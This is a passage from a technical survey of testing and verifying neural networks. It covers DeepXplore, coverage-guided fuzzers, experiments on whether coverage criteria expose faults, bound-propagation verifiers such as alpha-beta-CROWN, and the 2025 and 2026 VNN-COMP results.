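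These shares are weak evidence of the criterion's value. The search starts with an adversarial attack, so some of its tests would fool the network whether or not they met the criterion's conditions on neurons. Sun and colleagues did not report how often the attack succeeded alone, and they gave no coverage score for VGG16.

### DeepXplore's joint search

DeepXplore had already run on VGG16 in 2017. It looks for images on which several networks disagree, and tries to activate new neurons at the same time. Suppose three classifiers all assign a seed image to class c. DeepXplore picks one of them at random, say the third, and follows the gradient of this sum:

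F₁(c) + F₂(c) − λ₁ · F₃(c) + λ₂ · v

Here F₁(c) is the probability that the first network gives to class c, and likewise for the other two. The last term, v, is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Raising the sum keeps the probability of the original class high in two networks, lowers it in the third and increases the inactive neuron's output. After each gradient step, DeepXplore runs all three networks. When their predictions differ, it saves the image, updates the coverage record and moves to the next seed.

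A rule-based filter adjusts each gradient so that the image stays plausible. In the lighting mode, for example, every pixel must change by the same amount. DeepXplore does not cap the distance from the seed, because its oracle is disagreement between networks, not closeness to a labelled image.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per run. They used a laptop with a graphics processor.

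| Task | Neurons in the three networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52; 148; 268 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering a car | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | 402; 602; 802 | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 402; 102; 212 | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

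The network with 14,888 neurons is VGG16, which has 13.6 million ReLUs. Counting each feature map as one neuron, including those in the pooling layers, and adding the neurons in the fully connected layers gives exactly 14,888. DeepXplore's neuron coverage on VGG16 therefore has about 1/900 as many targets as a criterion with one target per ReLU. As with Sun and colleagues' groups, part of the gain in scale comes from using a less demanding coverage criterion.

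DeepXplore took about 45 seconds and 35 seeds to cover every neuron outside the fully connected layers in each ImageNet network. Pei and colleagues left those layers out because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. One likely reason is that a search on neuron outputs gets stuck when a neuron is inactive. Following the weighted sum instead, as in the G3 example, would avoid this.

The two goals also conflict, since raising λ₂ from 0 to 1 on MNIST increased neuron coverage by only about one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The step size matters more. On ImageNet, finding the first disagreement took 1.06 seconds on average with a step of 10, but 9.3 seconds with a step of 0.01 and 6.66 seconds with a step of 100. On MNIST, the fastest step tried was 0.01. A tester therefore has to tune these settings for each set of networks, which is unnecessary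 with an LP.

Pei and colleagues also tested how different two networks must be for the search to work, by comparing a small digit classifier with altered copies of itself. When the copy differed by one filter per convolutional layer, DeepXplore needed 70 steps on average to find a disagreement. When the training data differed by 100 of the 60,000 images, it needed 616. When the training data differed by only one image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

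If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore cannot detect it. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. The argument is weaker for the ImageNet networks they tested, which were trained on the same photographs. Two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, also have nearly the same design.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it triggers new behaviour, such as reaching a branch of the code that no earlier input had reached, and later alters it again. Small random changes can therefore build up into an input that a single random change would almost never produce. The method has found many serious bugs in ordinary software.

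*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. Because a network runs nearly the same code for every input, the tool compares neuron outputs instead of which branches ran. For each input it keeps, it stores a list of these outputs, often only from the last layer or the one before it. An altered input counts as new if its list is further than a set distance from every stored list.

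In the small network, suppose the tool has stored the second-layer outputs for (0.1, 0), which are (0.8, 1.2, 0), and the distance threshold is 0.5. The altered input (0.11, 0.01) gives (0.9, 1.35, 0), at a distance of 0.18, so the tool discards it. The input (0, −0.1) gives (0, 1.2, 0.8), at a distance of 1.13, so the tool keeps it and may alter it next. This measure doesn't depend on ReLUs and works for almost any type of network. But it has no upper limit, so a tester cannot say what share of the possible behaviour the tests have covered. The result also depends on the threshold. If it is too small, nearly every input counts as new and the measure no longer guides the search.

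TensorFuzz alters images by adding random noise, with an optional cap on the distance from the original seed. It favours recently added inputs, on the theory that they're more likely to lead to new behaviour. It doesn't use gradients, so it can look for faults that gradients can't help locate, such as a calculation that returns "not a number" (NaN), the value for undefined results like 0/0. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula for its error. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST caused a NaN, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that TensorFuzz also beat random search at finding inputs on which a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy disagree.

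The LPs and MILPs in earlier sections would miss both kinds of fault, because they describe the network with exact arithmetic. Odena and Goodfellow make this point about Reluplex and argue for additional tests that run the actual software.

*DeepHunter* (2018) applied the same loop to larger image classifiers. It covers seven networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria. Its changes are meant to preserve the content of the image, so that the seed's label still applies. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepHunter limits both how many pixels change and how much any pixel can change. It also favors seeds it has altered less often, but every seed can still be selected.

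Random changes waste many runs, but each run takes very little time on a graphics processor. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) batch the whole loop, choosing seeds, altering them, running the network and updating coverage for many inputs at once. Each input in a batch can have its own permitted range for every pixel and its own condition on the output. The step size is proportional to the permitted range, so inputs with wider ranges change more. With a scale of 0.1, for instance, each step covers a tenth of the range.

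They tested six networks for traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet against more than 400 requirements. Their fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs as one that runs a single input at a time, and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. These are best cases and may come from different networks, but the gap suggests that most of the extra runs found nothing new. The baseline is also slow by design. TensorFuzz already ran the network on batches in 2018, although Zhang and Sui point out that it still altered the inputs outside the batch calculation.

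The fuzzer can alter an input with gradient steps as well as random noise, so fuzzing and gradient search are no longer clearly separate methods. When it takes gradient steps, it uses the coverage record mainly to choose which inputs to alter further, and the gradient to choose how to alter them.

### Which methods researchers use

The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists 36 coverage-guided fuzzers for neural networks, using the term broadly enough to include DeepXplore. It sorts them by how they alter inputs.

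| Way of altering inputs | Fuzzers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15 | DeepXplore |
| Search by trial and selection | 11 | DeepEvolution |
| Random changes that keep the meaning | 7 | DeepHunter |
| Generative model | 3 | CAGFuzz |

Gradients remain the most common choice, used by seven of the 12 fuzzers from 2023 and 2024. The search methods need no gradient. DeepEvolution, for example, keeps a population of image transformations, scores each by the neurons it newly activates, and derives the next generation from the best. Fuzzers with generative models try to avoid unrealistic images. CAGFuzz uses a network that translates images from one style to another, and a newer tool, GENFUZZER, uses a diffusion model to repaint parts of an image according to a text description. The generative model limits the search to images it can produce, so a tester may miss faults outside that range.

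These methods can handle large networks, but most of the experiments still use small ones. Of the 89 studies in the survey, 64 use MNIST and only 25 use ImageNet. LeNet is the most common type of network, appearing in 50 studies, compared with 44 for VGG and 41 for ResNet. Of the 36 fuzzers, 29 are used on image classification. The survey counts published papers, so it does not show what companies use. It also leaves out preprints with fewer than ten citations, so it probably undercounts the newest work.

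Guo and colleagues add that researchers have rarely examined how much coverage guidance contributes, as opposed to the search for wrong answers. Experiments on that question have had mostly discouraging results.

### Test inputs for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a tester can't change the text in the small steps that gradient search depends on. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a backward pass can show how to adjust them, but the adjusted list almost never matches a real token. The tester has to replace it with a nearby token, which may undo the improvement or change the meaning of the sentence.

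Exact methods face the same obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token, and roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length are possible. A mixed-integer program would need a million 0/1 variables to represent the choice of tokens, in addition to the variables for the neurons. Closeness to a labelled example is also no longer a usable oracle, because a small edit such as inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer.

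One response is to select tests from existing text instead of generating new ones. The tester runs a large pool of prompts and repeatedly picks the one that adds the most coverage. This method requires only forward runs, and every test is natural text, but it cannot find a fault that no prompt in the pool triggers. Guo and colleagues describe a coverage criterion for Transformers called MNCOVER. It divides the range of each neuron's output during training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach, ignoring words and connections between words that matter little. They used it to shrink test sets by dropping inputs that added no coverage, then compared the error rates of the full and reduced sets.

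Random mutation can also be applied to text. TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces single characters, and Odena and Goodfellow used it on a language model that writes one character at a time. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that it again did better than random search at triggering unwanted behaviour. Random character edits mostly produce misspellings, so later tools make larger edits meant to preserve meaning. TESTRNN replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps and deletes words, though deleting a word can easily change what a sentence says. CoCoFuzzing preserves meaning more reliably because it tests models that summarise computer code. It renames variables or adds statements that never run. Neither edit changes what the program does, so the summary should stay much the same.

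A tester can also have another language model write the tests, either by paraphrasing a question or by inventing a new one on a given topic. The results are usually fluent, unlike most random edits. The tester can then keep the prompts that add coverage, as in any other fuzzer. However, the second model tends to write the kinds of text that were common in its training data, so rare cases may stay untested. A person or another model must also judge the answers.

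Coverage-guided testing of language models was still rare in 2025. The survey lists text generation as an application for only one of its 36 fuzzers, RNN-Test, and code summarisation for one other. It lists TensorFuzz only under image classification, despite that tool's language-model experiment. RNN-Test works on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Guo and colleagues write that coverage-guided testing of GPT-style models remains "largely unexplored". They also warn that recording the internal states of models with billions of neuron outputs takes a lot of time and memory, and suggest estimating coverage from a sample.

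## Experiments on whether coverage finds faults

DeepCover, DeepConcolic and DeepCT use hours of solver time to reach neuron states that no earlier test reached. This is useful only if test sets with higher coverage expose more faults. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on neuron coverage, the simplest criterion.

### Full coverage from 25 images

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment on this in the paper that introduced DeepCover. For each of their ten digit classifiers, they drew 25 images at random from the MNIST test set and gave every fully black pixel a random brightness between 0 and 0.1. Neuron coverage was almost 100% on all ten networks, but none of the images was an adversarial example. The LPs did find adversarial examples for all ten, so almost full neuron coverage does not show that a network has no adversarial examples.

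Sun and colleagues took this as a reason for stricter criteria. The experiment shows that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy, but not that a stricter criterion would have helped. Whatever their coverage, 25 slightly noisy images would probably have fooled none of the networks. Even 100,000 random samples per network had fooled only one of the ten.

Pei and colleagues had reported much lower scores a year earlier. All 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit classifiers. A different threshold probably explains most of the gap. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that the standard test images covered 100% of the neurons in the small convolutional network LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0, but 23.81% at 0.75. A neuron coverage score is therefore hard to interpret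 without knowing the threshold.

### Attacks pushed towards higher coverage

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that coverage tools find faults because they search for adversarial examples, and that coverage contributes little. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. If nearly every part of that space contains adversarial examples, a search for them will succeed whichever part the coverage criterion directs it to.

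*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises a related criticism, that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural images that the network gets wrong. On the first point, Bastani and colleagues used LPs to find misclassified images without changing any neuron's state, so a test set can cover an activation pattern and still miss the adversarial examples inside it. On the second, a classifier with 97% accuracy makes only about 300 mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images, far fewer than the thousands of neuron pairs in even a small network.

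The largest experiment on neuron coverage is by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term to the objective that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons. With weights on this term from 0 to 100,000, they ran the attacks on eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car, and produced 2,095 test sets of about 100 images each. Keeping the size fixed matters because a larger test set tends to have both higher coverage and more faults.

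For each test set, they measured how often the attack succeeded, how natural the images looked and how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. They then correlated each property with neuron coverage and counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
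| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. Their figures on defects better support the weaker conclusion that there is no consistent relation. Averaged over the networks, the correlation between coverage and attack success was between −0.38 and 0.10, depending on the attack and the threshold. For one fully connected network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it went from −0.67 to 0.76 when the threshold rose from 0 to 0.2. A measure whose correlation with attack success can change sign with the threshold is of little use to a tester, but that does not make it harmful.

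The attack's average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the largest weight, because an attack with two goals achieves less of each. This result does not show whether, of two test sets produced with equal effort, the one with higher coverage finds more faults.

The evidence on bias is mixed too. The average correlation between coverage and evenness was slightly positive for every attack and threshold, contrary to the paper's headline claim. Harel-Canada and colleagues also noticed that images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. In a separate, more persuasive experiment, they started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised their coverage by about 40%. Afterwards the network classified 45% of the images as 8, because making other digits resemble an 8 was an easy way for the attack to raise coverage.

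### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Supporters of coverage often cite a different kind of experiment, in which researchers add adversarial examples to a test set and check whether its coverage rises. It usually does, and DeepGauge found this for most of its criteria. But adversarial examples contain unusual patterns of noise as well as being misclassified, and either difference from ordinary images could raise the coverage.

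In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage criteria respond to errors or only to adversarial noise. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) review the experiment in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Yuan and colleagues added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images but kept only versions that the network still classified as before. Since these images cause no new errors, they expected them to get lower coverage than the full test set of 10,000 ordinary images. This happened only with NLC, their own criterion, and they concluded that the other criteria were responding to the noise.

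Adding tests can lower the NLC score, because NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. In an example from Kim and colleagues, two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

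In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on five language models. They tested seven coverage criteria, including some for combinations of neurons within a layer and across layers. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage was much better at measuring variety, tracking the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30 of 33. It therefore seems usable for measuring how varied a test set is, but very poor for measuring how many errors the test set causes.

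### Whether stricter criteria do better

Defenders of sign-sign and combinatorial coverage can argue, correctly in principle, that the failure of a weak criterion does not show that a strong one fails. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single image with both satisfies neuron coverage, so the tester never tries a stop sign on an empty road. DeepCT's criterion would also require an image with only a stop sign, one with only a vehicle, and one with neither.

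The experiments so far give this reply little support. DeepCover's results on the ten digit classifiers can be used to compare four criteria that require very different numbers of tests.

| Criterion | Test pairs per network | Average adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 3,478 to 20,459 | 9.8% |
| Sign-value | 3,490 to 23,203 | 4.2% |
| Value-sign | 95 to 312 | 8.3% |
| Value-value | 95 to 293 | 10.2% |

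Sign-sign coverage produces far more adversarial examples in total only because it generates far more tests. Each test is about as likely to be adversarial as one for value-value coverage, which is much easier to satisfy. Li and colleagues' explanation predicts this, since the LP searches for the nearest suitable input to a real image whichever of the four criteria is used. The comparison is not entirely fair to sign-sign coverage, because value-value tests must change a neuron's value fivefold, which may take them further from the seed and make a wrong answer more likely. In the DeepConcolic experiments, however, a smaller share of tests were adversarial for sign-sign coverage than for plain neuron coverage.

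Usman and colleagues tested sign-sign coverage directly, though between whole feature maps instead of single neurons. When they replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 digits with adversarial examples, sign-sign coverage rose from zero, while neuron coverage stayed the same at three of the four thresholds. This is the best evidence for the stricter criterion, but the adversarial examples came from a one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 0.3. Usman and colleagues did not compare them with random noise of the same size, a comparison that the results of Yuan and of Ren make essential.

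The same study also casts doubt on sign-sign coverage as a measure of variety. Coverage was 0% both for 800 images of a single digit and for 800 images of all ten. It rose in DeepCover's experiment as digits were added, but the number of images also grew.

Some results are more favourable. *NPC* (2022) proposes a criterion based on the paths of neurons that matter most to a decision, and reports that it mostly rises with both natural errors and adversarial examples, while neuron coverage does not always. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also reaches some positive conclusions, and finds that criteria based on network structure complement those that are not. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, also recommends using both kinds. No published study seems to have tested whether DeepCT's scores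 rise with the number of faults found.

### Coverage as a guide for the search

A coverage criterion that measures quality badly could still help a search find failures. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient attacks, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison. The replication confirmed that coverage-guided methods find fewer failures than gradient attacks. But the failures they find are different, and retraining a network on the inputs from gradient attacks did not fix them.

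This supports using coverage guidance to supplement gradient attacks, but the benefit looks small. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, coverage guidance increased the number of adversarial inputs by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. In DeepXplore, rewarding newly activated neurons reduced the number of disagreements found on MNIST. A gain of a few percent may justify reading neuron outputs during runs that the tester needs anyway, but it hardly justifies a separate solver call for every neuron pair.

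### Faults other than adversarial examples

Nearly all these studies treat adversarial examples as the faults. Kim and colleagues object that developers use "fault" more broadly, to include mistakes in the training code and badly chosen training settings. They suggest evaluating coverage with mutants, which are copies of a network that each contain a deliberate fault. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals the difference between the mutant and the original.

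Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary test images killed 44 of them, and images with adversarial noise that left the original network's predictions unchanged killed 46. A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the noisy images were better, but the usual measure counts adversarial examples, and none of those images would have counted. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial examples are a narrow proxy. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether coverage predicts how many mutants a test set kills.

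Usman and colleagues tried another kind of fault, a backdoor. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 training digits so that the network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7. They then mixed such digits into the test set, up to a share of 10%, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 89.6%. Sign-sign coverage stayed at 0% and neuron coverage hardly changed. Neuron boundary coverage rose, probably because a white square in a normally black corner pushes some neurons outside their usual range.

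The narrow-proxy reply is therefore the best supported of the three, but it weakens the arguments for and against coverage equally, because DeepCover, DeepConcolic and DeepCT also present adversarial examples as evidence that their tests are useful. Kim and colleagues note that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks.

### How realistic the generated inputs are

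A fault matters more if the system is likely to receive the input that triggers it. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how realistic the test images were with two scores from research on image generators, both computed with a network trained on photographs. One of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the generated images with the originals as a group, and a lower value means a closer match. Between one pair of test sets, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the images were visibly noisier. They also found that DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool, had turned many road scenes completely white, which left nothing to steer by, but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer.

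Solvers avoid this extreme because they minimise the change. A digit from DeepCover usually remains easy to read, but the change shows as a faint speckle. This is because LP solutions tend to lie at corners, where almost every pixel is at one of its limits. For a pair in the first hidden layer of DeepCover's largest digit classifier, the LP has only 77 conditions on neurons. At a typical corner, at least 708 of the 784 pixels must therefore either change by exactly the maximum amount t or be fully black or white. Whether a pixel gets lighter or darker depends on the network's weights.

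A camera or scanner would almost never produce such a pattern by chance, and ordinary noise rarely has the same effect. Solver-made inputs are therefore most relevant where an attacker can alter the input. Elsewhere, they show that a network's decision is fragile, but not that the network will fail in use.

The distance limit also excludes many changes that occur in use. If someone writes a digit one pixel further to the left, the image looks the same to a reader, but pixels along the edge of the stroke can go from black to white. The L-infinity distance is then close to 1, ten times the limit of 0.1 that testers often set for MNIST, so a solver within that limit would never generate the shifted digit.

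## Exact search on graphics processors

Specialised verifiers have largely replaced CPLEX and Gurobi for exact search on neural networks. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, such as "the network classifies every image in this region as a 3". It tries to prove the property. If the property is false, the verifier can return a counterexample, an input that violates the property, which a tester can use as a test input.

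A tester can also turn a coverage target into a property. To cover the neuron G3 in the small network, for example, the tester cuts the network off after G3 and uses the verifier to try to prove that G3's sum is never positive. A counterexample is an input that activates G3, while a proof means that no input in the region activates it under any activation pattern.

The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), from a team now based at the University of Illinois. It and its closest rivals work in three stages:

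1. A gradient attack such as PGD searches the region for a counterexample.
2. If the attack fails, the verifier passes linear bounds through the layers to limit how far the output can go. If the limit rules out a violation, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, the verifier picks an open neuron, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and bounds each case again. It repeats this until it has closed every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

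### Bounds without an LP solver

Suppose the property is that G3's sum stays below 1 for every input within 0.1 of (0.1, 0). In this region, a lies between 0 and 0.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum's true maximum is 0.8, but the best upper bound from the relaxed LP was 1.25.

Bound propagation replaces each open ReLU with straight lines above and below it. F2's sum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output is at most 0.1 − b. F3's sum lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so its output is at most 0.075 − 0.25a + 0.25b. G3 gives F1 a negative weight, so F1 needs a lower line instead. Its output is at least α(4a + b) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines into −f1 + 4f2 + 9f3 gives an upper limit on G3's sum:

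1.075 − 2.25a − 1.75b − α(4a + b)

This is largest at a = 0 and b = −0.1, where it equals 1.25 + 0.1α. A slope of 1 therefore gives a bound of 1.35, and a slope of 0 gives 1.25, the same as the LP. The verifier optimizes the slopes with gradient steps, much as training optimizes weights. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes.

A bound of 1.25 does not prove the property, so the verifier has to split. If it splits on F3, the inactive case has f3 = 0 and a bound of 0.8. In the active case, f3 is exactly b − a, and with a slope of 1 for F1 the bound is also 0.8. Both bounds are below 1, so one split completes the proof.

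Each split also restricts the inputs. F3 is active only where b is at least a, so the verifier can add a multiple of b − a to any upper limit there. For example, F1's sum, 4a + b, can reach 0.9 in the region as a whole, but where F3 is active, the sum is at most 4a + b + 4(b − a) = 5b, which is at most 0.5. The multiplier, here 4, is the β in the tool's name, and gradient steps tune it too.

These calculations use only multiplications and additions like those in an ordinary run of the network, with no matrix to factorise. Every case uses the same weights with different slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in one batch.

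When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges can work better than splitting the neurons. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits input ranges on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Why the search can still be complete

Any permitted slopes and multipliers give a valid bound, so, rounding errors aside, the verifier can stop tuning them early without wrongly closing a case. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general principle that if an over-approximation of the network satisfies a property, the network does too. Stopping early gives a looser bound, however, so a case that a fully solved LP would have closed may stay open, and the verifier then has to split it again.

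The splitting must end because the network has finitely many neurons. Once a case fixes the state of every open neuron, the network is linear within that case and the problem is an ordinary LP. The verifier can tune the multipliers to reach the LP's optimum, or pass the problem to an LP solver. If the optimum violates the property, the LP's solution is a real counterexample. The method is therefore complete, which is the usual word for "exact" in work on verifiers. With many open neurons, the search can still take far too long.

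### Cutting planes from CPLEX

Splitting and cutting planes are two ways past the limit that Salman and colleagues proved for relaxing each neuron separately. The earlier constraint that F2 and F3 cannot both be active near (0.1, 0), which tightened the LP's bound on G3, is a cutting plane. Early bound propagation methods could not use such constraints because they treated each neuron separately.

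GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each cut its own multiplier, much like the β for a split. Commercial solvers are good at finding cuts, so GCP-CROWN encodes the network as a MILP and runs CPLEX on it. It uses only the cuts that CPLEX finds and does the branching on the graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues chose CPLEX because Gurobi does not let users extract its cuts. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all of OVAL20, a benchmark of small image classifiers. On the harder OVAL21, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool from the 2021 competition.

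CPLEX still has to handle a MILP of the network, which limits how large the network can be. BICCOS, a 2024 successor, gets its cuts from the search, without a MILP solver. For example, if the verifier has already ruled out counterexamples in which F2 and F3 are both active, any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them inactive, which is the same cut as before.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses each split to tighten the bounds on other neurons. Suppose the verifier in the example splits on F2 instead of F3. With F2 active, the bound on G3 stays at 1.25 if the verifier keeps its old range for F3. But F2 is active only when b is negative, and then b − a is never positive in the region. F3 must therefore be inactive, which lowers the bound to 0.8. The team reports that Clip-and-Verify can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when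 verifying stability conditions for neural controllers.

Some of these tools still use commercial solvers. α,β-CROWN uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks, with neuron bounds it computes by propagation, and needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, uses Gurobi for its LPs. No tool in the 2026 competition lists a CPLEX licence.

### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

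The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose one with a 24 GB graphics card. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

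*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones for the competition held in Lisbon in July 2026. The table gives the regular-track results for the six highest-ranked tools of 2026.

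| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Settled 2025 (of 2,699) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Settled 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | not entered | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

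In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 55% of the regular instances, found counterexamples for 40% and left 5% unsettled. In 2026 it proved 59%, found counterexamples for 35% and failed on 6%. The 2026 regular track had more benchmarks, and some of the new ones were hard, so the drop in the share settled does not mean that the tool got worse.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers in the regular track.

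Nearly a third of the 2026 instances (1,080 of 3,373) come from one easy benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have just 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs. Without it, the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settled falls from 94% to 91%. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on a range of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Broken | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
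| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

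Exact search on the ACAS Xu networks has improved much since 2017. When Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on them that year, some properties took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) demonstrates how to run these checks from MATLAB.

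VGG16 is the largest network in the competition by number of weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Unlike a general-purpose LP solver, bound propagation can work directly from the shared convolutional weights. The properties vary in difficulty, from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A small enough region leaves few neurons open even in a large network, so this result does not mean that α,β-CROWN could prove every property a tester might want for VGG16.

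Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed a benchmark based on six convolutional classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had run on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst classifier. The benchmark includes many of these slow images by design, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 instances in the competition.

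Difficulty also depends on how the weights represent the function. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more open neurons. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's instances in 2025 and all 120 in 2026, although the set of instances had changed.

### What exact search adds to a gradient attack

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation, but never splits. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting contributes.

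SuperSimple proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This is partly because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card and returned no results on some benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that simple bound propagation can prove, which explains why SuperSimple proved none there. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the proofs need more than the first two stages.

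Counterexamples are a different matter. SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, a difference of 175.

| Source of the difference | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Six benchmarks on which SuperSimple returned no results | 95 |
| Two artificial benchmarks that test verifiers for errors | 61 |
| All other benchmarks | 19 |

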